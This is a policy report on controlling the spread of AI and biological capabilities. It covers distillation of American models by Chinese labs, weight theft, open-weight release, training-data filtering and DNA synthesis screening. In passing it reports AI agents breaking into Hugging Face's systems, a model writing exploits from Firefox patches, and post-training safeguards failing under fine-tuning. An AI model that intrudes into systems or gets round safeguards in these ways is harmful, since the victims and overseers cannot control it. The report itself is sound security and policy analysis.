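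Fixing a flaw in open-source software can also reveal the flaw to attackers, because developers often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and an attacker can compare the two versions. Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 do this with Firefox, and it produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim.

The head start that closed models have over open ones gives defenders less protection than its length in months suggests. If a company uses a closed model to find a hundred software flaws but takes weeks to deliver the repairs, attackers can use a weaker open model to exploit the flaws in the meantime. Faster updates would help more than another month of lag, at least for software that updates itself. Hospitals and factories often run equipment that nobody can update quickly, so a longer lag is more useful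 to them.

### How distillation works

Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, lets a rival gain some of the teacher's abilities without obtaining its weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

First the developer chooses a skill, such as writing code, and prepares thousands of questions that require it. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them. It then removes the bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works. Finally it trains the student on the remaining answers, adjusting the student's weights to make each word the teacher wrote more probable. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would.

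Developers can train a model using a small number of another model's answers. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

The developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts against a list of criteria, then train the student to earn better grades. This lets the student learn from its own attempts as well as from the teacher's examples.

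### What American developers alleged

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic closed.

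In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators. It alleged that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. TechInformed reports that other American developers have made similar complaints.

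Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't inspect the records. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a company gained, because ten thousand difficult, well-chosen problems may improve a model more than a million routine ones.

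Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, went further in July, saying Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, which Moonshot denies, according to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*. The dates are consistent with both accounts. Fable 5 was available for a few days in June and again from 1 July, and K3 came out in July, so Moonshot had little time to build a model around it. But a developer can add distilled data late in training, and Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

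China's commerce ministry called the American threats "AI hegemonism". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry later described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. The Straits Times notes that distillation is not illegal in itself. The American complaint is about how Chinese companies got access to the models and trained rival ones against the developers' terms of use.

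### The response in Washington

The US government has mostly issued warnings. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* describes a White House memo from April in which Kratsios accused China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), Uren doubted that the US plan would worry Chinese labs. In July, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, who defended distillation and made no concrete commitments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List.

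On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cyber security agency CISA issued a joint advisory alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Five weeks later no company was on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), in the newsletter China Tech Bite.

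American developers have themselves done more to obstruct distillation. Anthropic looks for coordinated accounts sending the same kind of request thousands of times, and shares what it finds with other laboratories and cloud providers. In October it also stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which distillers could exploit to extract Claude's reasoning.

These defences seem to have had some effect. A person familiar with Zhipu told Reuters that they were part of the reason for the delay to GLM-5.5. But Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). A distiller needs only one good teacher model, so it can use whichever one has the weakest defences. If a good teacher's weights are public, nobody can block distillers from using it.

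### How much ability distillation transfers

Distillation works well for skills that the examples cover. In DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1, R1 solved about 80% of the problems in a demanding mathematics competition. A much smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs solved 73%. The same small model solved only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers.

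Training on another model's outputs transfers much less outside those skills. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. People rated the results almost as highly as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed the models had mainly picked up its style and improved very little on tasks the training examples did not cover. The two results are compatible because R1's outputs contained worked reasoning for the kind of problem in the test, and the Qwen model had already learned a good deal of mathematics.

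A student model also can't learn from answers that the teacher model refuses to give. That may be why Kimi K3 does better in general than in cyber attacks, where American models' safeguards block many requests. If so, those safeguards slow the spread of dangerous abilities as well as hindering direct misuse, though a developer can still train cyber skills in other ways.

Nobody has measured how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation, and the Institute for Progress only inferred its estimate. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The controlled experiments make it plausible that distillation contributed a lot in coding and mathematics, but they are weaker evidence that a company could use it to surpass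 the model it distils from.

### Protecting the file from thieves

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND list 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting an unknown software flaw. They also define five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

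| Level | Attacker | Resources that RAND assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

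To move up the levels, a developer has to keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people near them and check those people more carefully. At level 5 it would have to isolate the weights almost completely, which would make it hard to serve millions of customers. RAND thought level 5 was out of reach in 2024 and would require help from national security agencies.

Companies say what their security is meant to withstand, but outsiders can rarely test these claims. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter standard that it expected to stop most attackers, including criminal groups. The standard excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, which suggests roughly level 3. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do, but this doesn't show that the company has reached them. The leading developers are probably near level 3, while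 the rivals that most concern Washington can attack at level 4 or 5.

One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, for example, a thief would need about ten weeks to move a 750-gigabyte file, which gives the company time to notice. The limit works because the file is large, so it would do little to protect a small model or a page of notes describing a new algorithm.

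A state that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, so theft may not spread a capability as widely as publication does. But theft defeats efforts to deny models to the states that chip controls are meant to slow down, and the victim may not know who has the capability.

### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried before to control technology that could be copied as a file. Until late 1996 it classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Companies could usually sell mass-market products abroad only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher with access to about 120 workstations found one in eight days. American customers could buy 128-bit versions, which had 2⁸⁸ times as many possible keys.

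Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not restrict books. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and turned it back into working software.

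Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued because the government wanted him to get a licence before publishing his own encryption method. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing rules violated his freedom of speech. The court later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the ruling, so Bernstein never got a final victory. In an earlier case, a court upheld the government's refusal to let someone export code on a disk, even though anyone could export the same code in a book.

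Businesses also opposed the controls. A 1999 survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from anyone. In January 2000 the government let companies export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a technical review. People could post free source code online if they told the government where it was. Restrictions remained for a few embargoed countries.

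The controls did delay the use of strong encryption in ordinary products, which may have been what intelligence agencies mainly wanted. The controls also left weak encryption in software for years. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still force many websites to use the old export-grade keys.

### How model weights differ from encryption code

Weights resemble encryption code because one person can publish them for the whole world and foreign developers offer alternatives. But a programmer can write a basic version of RSA, an encryption method, in a few lines from a textbook description, so controlling the software was never likely to keep the method from anyone competent. Nobody can write out 750 billion weights from a description, and producing new ones for a frontier model may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A government therefore has a much better chance of stopping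 the first release of a model than it had with encryption, if the developer is within its reach.

The claim that publishing is speech also looks weaker for weights than for source code. Bernstein could say that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but people can't read weights that way, although researchers do study them. The Biden administration avoided the question, since its AI Diffusion Rule, now abandoned, would have controlled only unpublished weights.

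Finally, encryption mostly protects people, so its spread did more to secure the internet than to endanger it. An open-weight model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and whether it does more good than harm depends on who acts faster. The failure of the encryption controls shows how hard it is to recall published files, but publishing every model might not turn out as well as the spread of encryption did.

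### Restricting Chinese open-weight models

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and American proposals to restrict them range from procurement rules to a complete ban. Senator Josh Hawley's January 2025 bill would have prohibited importing Chinese AI technology. China Tech Bite describes a narrower approach in Washington that combines bans on government purchases with defences against distillation and support for American open models. The White House's voluntary testing framework has so far left out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

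A ban on government purchases can keep a model with hidden flaws out of government systems. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would restrict its access to American chips and cloud services, and might delay its next model, but Americans could still download the current one. A law against downloading would deter companies that fear fines, but a criminal could still get the file from a server abroad. None of these measures would keep an attacker from getting a model that has already been released, so anyone who wants to prevent that has to persuade the developer or the Chinese government before the release.

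They would also deprive everyone else of the benefits of open models. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' data to a supplier, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. The Fable 5 order has made that independence more valuable to foreign customers. Open models are also often cheaper. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

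Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that openness helps defenders most, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit. He says attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

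Delangue's example is a good argument for keeping models like GLM-5.2 available, since attackers already have them and withdrawing them would take a useful tool from defenders. It is a weaker argument for publishing the first model with a new and dangerous ability. Because a developer cannot take back a published model, it has reason to wait six months, and it can still publish then if the danger turns out to be small.

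## Can training data be used as a control point?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take back what the model learned. But it can leave dangerous material out of the training data beforehand, and a government can try to keep such material away from anyone who would train a model on it. Neither approach works well for the ordinary text used to train general-purpose models, but both look more promising for a small body of biological data, especially data that laboratories have not produced yet.

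### Public text

Sastry and colleagues rated data low for detectability and concentrated supply, and medium for the other two properties that make an input governable. Text from the public internet probably deserves lower ratings. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens, which is 60 terabytes at roughly four bytes per token. That fits on a handful of large hard drives, which use too little electricity for a power company to notice.

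Keeping people from getting public text is just as hard, because it comes from millions of websites and a nonprofit called Common Crawl gives away copies of billions of pages. Courts can make law-abiding developers more careful about what they use. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, but the settlement did not stop anyone else from downloading the same books.

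Tokens are easy to count, but the count doesn't measure how much a model will learn from them. A model would probably learn more from a million tokens of chemistry textbooks than from a million tokens of advertising.

### Private data

Developers also train on data that never appeared on the public internet. They have records of what users asked and which answers those users accepted. They pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write worked solutions to difficult problems. They build or buy training environments, which are automatically scored practice versions of software or office tasks, so that a model can attempt the same task thousands of times.

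The owner of this data can withhold it like any other trade secret, and a government can forbid its sale abroad. The United States already does this for some personal data. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 prohibits or restricts deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to bulk data on Americans, which for human genomes means data on more than 100 people.

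Private data is much easier to withhold than public text, but it is no easier to detect, and a stolen copy is as good as the original. Rivals can also produce their own data. Alibaba and Tencent can collect it from their hundreds of millions of users, and a Chinese developer can hire Chinese doctors to create medical data. Withholding American data would slow a Chinese developer and raise its expenses, but the developer might recover part of the loss by distillation, which means training its model on an American model's answers, since those answers reflect the private data behind them.

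### What synthetic data changes

Synthetic data, which is training data that AI models generate, weakens data controls most in fields where a computer can check the answer. For example, a model can attempt thousands of programming problems, and the developer can train on the attempts that pass the tests. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind presented in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games. It then beat the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by 100 games to none. A developer that can generate its training data this way needs chips more than data, so a government that wants to slow it down has to control compute instead.

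Synthetic data can't replace measurements that nobody has made. A model can predict how a new drug will behave in the body, but someone has to test the drug to check the prediction. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a report by the US National Academies, notes that high-quality biological datasets are rare outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

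Unpublished measurements of dangerous viruses fit the four properties much better than web pages do. Producing them takes money and expertise, so the supply is fairly concentrated, and governments fund or license many of the laboratories. Rules can define the data by virus, property measured and quantity. A laboratory can also keep others from accessing its data until it publishes them.

### Deep Ignorance

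Developers can act on their own by filtering a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes open-weight models safer. A team from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens.

Some of the models learned from unfiltered text. For the others, the team removed documents about dual-use biology, knowledge that could help with both medicine and weapons. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up more than 8% of the collection. A milder filter, for the last stage of training, ran the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering used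 less than 1% as much compute as training.

The team then gave the models exam questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the harder version, where a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. In other subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

The more important test was whether further training could restore the knowledge. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on some 300 million tokens of relevant text. That takes little computing, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. They think good data would be harder to get. Their own text came from a collection of datasets and tests that cost more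 than $200,000 to make, and it was only a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge.

The filtered models still answered well when given a passage that contained the answer, so a model that can search the web could make up for some of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the user could then have searched without the model. That is true of a single fact, but it is less reassuring if a capable model can combine twenty papers that a novice would not understand. When the team added another safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes dangerous text, the models failed even when given the passage. No defence the team tried withstood further training combined with supplied information.

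The developer of a closed model could make use of this weakness by leaving hazardous biology out of the training data and connecting the model to a restricted library only when a vetted scientist is using it. Anyone else who jailbroke the model would then get less hazardous information from it.

The models were small and much less capable than others of their size, and the questions tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to make anything. A frontier model might work out more of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works only for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, because similar experiments with toxic language had worse results. If so, filtering would do little to prevent hacking, since a model that is good at ordinary programming has already learned much of what it needs to find software flaws.

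### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 works like a language model but predicts the next letter of a genome instead of the next word. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, developed it with Nvidia and released it in February 2025. The developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code from more than 128,000 genomes, and anyone can download the weights. They left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025).

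The exclusion had the intended effect on the released model. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) notes that the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at predictions about human viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for ESM3, a protein model whose developers left out viral proteins.

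Later tests suggest that the effect may not last once other people can modify the model. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that further training could restore some of the missing ability, though the recovery was modest and the retrained model did only somewhat better than guessing on one task. Their finding supports the proposal for data controls, which several of them helped write. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that excluded knowledge came back quickly in some cases, and that the original model may already have contained some of it, perhaps because related organisms have so much in common.

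Evo 2's exclusion therefore looks less durable than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, although the models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The missing data is also easier to find. Scientists have published the genomes of human viruses for decades, so a developer that leaves them out cannot stop others from adding them. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who worked on both Evo 2 and the test by Black and colleagues, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers currently have to guess which data is dangerous. She wants legitimate researchers to have access to dangerous data, but thinks "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

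### Graded access to biological data

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues), published in *Science* in February 2026, proposes an alternative in which governments limit access to a narrow range of new pathogen data, much as they already limit access to medical records. A companion paper by an overlapping group, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels.

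| Level | Data, in general terms | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of who used what |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or escape detection | Proof of identity |
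| 3 | How easily human viruses spread, how ill they make people and how they resist immunity or drugs | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural ones | Screening in advance |

At the upper levels, the data would stay in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system run by the data's custodian. Scientists would send their code to the system and receive only results that had passed a check. OpenSAFELY already gives researchers in England access to health records this way. A developer could train a model inside the system but could not remove the weights if the data was hazardous enough.

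The custodian would vet scientists and their institutions and have them sign agreements on what they may do. Unlike many earlier American biosafety rules, these requirements would apply to companies as well as to laboratories with government grants. The vetting has to work even when applicants lie. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* mentions five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins.

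Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. A scientist would classify the data before collecting it, a committee would review the decision by a fixed deadline, and the scientist could appeal. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, could start with its own version if Congress took too long.

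NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would set levels of access to the models, instead of the data, according to each tool's risk. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats data governance as one part of prevention, alongside controls on AI models, biological tools, DNA orders and laboratories.

The Science proposal would not restrict existing data, so the virus genomes that Evo 2's developers excluded would remain free to download. Its value depends on whether future models will need new laboratory measurements to become dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues think they will, because it is hard to tell from a genome alone how a virus will behave in a body. But they acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and that their levels would need to be revised if this approach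 keeps improving. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogens would be enough or would have to cover much more of biology.

### The cost to science and pandemic preparedness

Open data lets scientists check each other's work or start studying a new virus without asking permission. Under NIH's existing privacy rules, committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some refusals seem arbitrary. The security measures would also be intrusive. For the upper levels, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest tracking how each user types and, at level 4, using facial recognition.

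They propose deadlines and appeals to prevent the worst delays, and they want public money for secure systems that small laboratories can use. The Science paper adds, in a passage quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), that poorer institutions and countries must not lose out. Trump and colleagues have the same worry about early access to biological AI models, where a developer's definition of a trusted user could favour institutions that already have prestige and government contacts. A common system might even make some data easier to use. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes replacing federal agencies' incompatible agreements with one graded framework.

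*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the University of Virginia, raises the hardest case for restricting data, which is an outbreak of a new pathogen. Scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus online in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But someone has to decide that an outbreak is significant, and China had reported only about 40 confirmed cases when the genome was posted. The vaccine designers also relied on years of earlier work on related coronaviruses, which an exemption for a current outbreak might not cover.

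A rule that kept the genome of any newly discovered virus open by default would deal with the first problem. The second is a real drawback, because the measurements that help someone design a better vaccine are often the ones that would make a model dangerous. Graded access would let vaccine researchers keep using those measurements, with some paperwork and delay. That burden seems acceptable for the top two levels, which few people need. It is harder to justify at level 1, which covers basic data on an enormous range of viruses, because restrictions there would affect far more scientists.

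Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers could release a biological model's weights with less worry if the data needed to make the model dangerous were hard to get.

### Who would be delayed

Controls on new hazardous data would restrict individuals and small groups the most, because they can download a model and rent a few chips, but most can't run the experiments that produce the data. A university laboratory or company that passed the vetting would still get the data, and the custodian would know who had it.

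A state can generate data with its own experiments. War on the Rocks describes a small biotechnology company that re-engineered a harmless virus to carry treatments into the brain, and says that states, companies and even some universities could do comparable work. Data controls might only force them to repeat what others have done, which could delay them by months or years depending on the experiment. Trump and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily judge what a model could learn from a dataset that a government keeps to itself, so they might not notice such work.

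Restricting biological measurements in one country delays a would-be attacker only until a laboratory in another country publishes similar ones. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their framework will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules.

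## Can access to dangerous biology be controlled through DNA suppliers?

The genomes of many dangerous viruses are already free to download, and controls on new data will not change that. But to make a virus from one of these genomes, someone first has to turn the sequence into physical DNA, and most laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies. The supplier learns who is ordering which sequence and can refuse the order.

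*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy published by the Institute for Progress, calls synthetic DNA the best control point in biology. It compares DNA with more than 200 other places to intervene, including sales of ordinary laboratory equipment, and finds none as promising. A DNA order may show that the buyer wants part of the smallpox virus, whereas an order for a pipette reveals nothing about the buyer's plans.

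### How suppliers screen orders

A customer sends the supplier a sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T. The supplier's software compares it with databases of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier makes and ships the DNA if nothing matches and the customer has passed its checks.

Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the software finds a match, an employee looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use. Many of these orders are legitimate, because people who develop vaccines and tests need genes from dangerous viruses. The supplier then decides whether to make the DNA, and it can report a suspicious customer to the authorities.

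Comparing sequences costs very little, and free software is available for it. Checking customers costs more, because someone has to look up their publications and employers and check sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer's check cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate.

### How many suppliers screen

About 200 companies sell DNA long enough to contain a whole gene. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU. Several of the largest belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have voluntarily screened orders for more than a decade. The industry has long claimed that consortium members account for around 80% of the world's capacity, but there seems to be no reliable public count of how many of the 200 companies screen.

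Suppliers have little commercial reason to screen orders. Screening takes staff time, delays some orders and occasionally means turning down a sale, while the whole world shares the benefit. Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon using synthetic DNA, so a supplier may also consider the risk remote. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, complains that a competitor that skips the checks may win the order.

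IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and 90% of those to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both targets were met, roughly 72% of suppliers would catch a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9). In IFP's model of an attacker's choices, raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly only above 50–60%.

IFP argues that screening can work without covering every supplier, as long as attackers can't tell which ones screen. It compares this with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped American police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars there had it.

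The comparison is useful but slightly overstates how well screening deters people. LoJack led the police to the thief, whereas a customer whose order is merely refused can try again. To deter people in the same way, suppliers have to keep records and report suspicious orders. IFP's model also requires far more than 2% coverage.

### Two tests of screening

Researchers linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, tested whether DNA suppliers would notice orders for fragments related to the 1918 influenza virus, which caused the deadliest pandemic of the 20th century. They placed orders with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

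The fragments were harmless by themselves and legal to sell, and the buyers were researchers with no intention of making a virus. Suppliers that checked their customers carefully might therefore have approved some of the orders. The result shows how rarely suppliers stopped an order, which is different from how often a terrorist would succeed. IFP acknowledges that people in the field have argued fiercely over the methods of such tests, but says that several unpublished studies, done with government and industry, also found screening inadequate. IFP's strategists had a short piece of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office, and nobody asked them any questions.

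In a 2025 *Science* study led by Microsoft researchers, Wittmann and colleagues tested screening software rather than DNA suppliers. They used AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs recognised the natural versions well but missed many of the redesigned ones, and some did much worse than others.

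The researchers alerted the software's developers before publishing, and most corrected their programs. The corrected software caught an average of about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to still work. Nobody made the proteins, so the study could not establish how many of the missed variants would have been dangerous. The researchers also put the sensitive details under graded access, much as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for new pathogen data.

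Developers fixed much of the software problem within months, but the improvements only help at companies that use the software. IFP therefore thinks governments should get more suppliers to screen before turning to AI-designed sequences. That order seems right, but the work on software can't wait long, because most programs flag sequences that resemble known threats, and AI tools are getting better at designing proteins that resemble nothing in nature.

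### Benchtop synthesisers

A benchtop synthesiser is a machine that lets a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it, so a supplier has no chance to check the sequence. According to IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, new chemistry and automation could make these machines far more capable and easier to obtain.

Before it starts a job, a DNA synthesizer can send the sequence to a screening service and wait for approval. Cryptography can keep a company's unpublished designs secret during the check. This would give governments a way to control how the machines are used after a sale, which they lack with AI chips because manufacturers have little control over chips they have sold.

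Under a US policy of November 2026, federally funded researchers can buy new machines only if the machines work this way. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that a government laboratory has checked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) that it does not cover the many machines already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it.

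### Which rules are binding

The US government first published guidance on screening in 2010, and for more than a decade it was voluntary. In 2024, the White House science office (OSTP) issued the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* under President Biden's executive order on AI. The framework was meant to require researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from suppliers that followed it.

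In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, but they missed the deadline by 15 months. The old framework's next stage was still due to begin on 13 October 2026. Suppliers were then supposed to start looking for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that eleven days before that date, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this.

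The replacement came on 5 November and will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers may buy only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more letters, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the screening software and the suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

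These penalties are much stronger than anything in the earlier guidance, but only recipients of federal money risk them, and an attacker is unlikely to be one. The policy can affect attackers only indirectly, if suppliers that want federally funded customers decide to screen everyone. Many probably will, since one procedure is simpler than two, but suppliers that sell only to private customers don't have this reason to screen. NIST must also do a great deal of work quickly, and Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the agency's funding was uncertain, according to 王.

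Certification may also conflict with IFP's advice against publishing lists of suppliers that screen, because researchers need to know which suppliers are certified. A law that covered every supplier in the country would avoid this conflict.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US framework of 2024 | Replaced in November 2026 | Nobody now |
| US policy of November 2026 | Phasing in until October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want their business |
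| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Bills in Congress | Nobody yet |
| UK screening guidance of 2024 | Published | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposal | Nobody until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it |

The Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the commerce secretary to require all gene suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House bill was introduced on 31 August and was still in committee as of Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so supporters will have to reintroduce them.

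Mandatory screening and record-keeping for DNA suppliers have unusually broad support. The signatories of an open letter calling for them in June included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American DNA suppliers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Suppliers that already screen would benefit because they would no longer lose business to those that don't. AI developers would gain a safeguard beyond their own in case someone gets dangerous advice from a model.

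IFP reports that the UK government has made mandatory screening a priority and that New Zealand has introduced legislation. The EU's proposal is mostly meant to loosen rules for biotechnology but includes screening as a security measure. American rules can also change what foreign companies do. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that suppliers abroad may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. According to IFP, at least one German supplier has already bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

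China matters more than any of these countries because it has the most suppliers. Some leading Chinese companies belong to the consortium and screen voluntarily, but American funding rules give the others little reason to screen if they sell mainly in China.

### Is DNA or skill harder to get?

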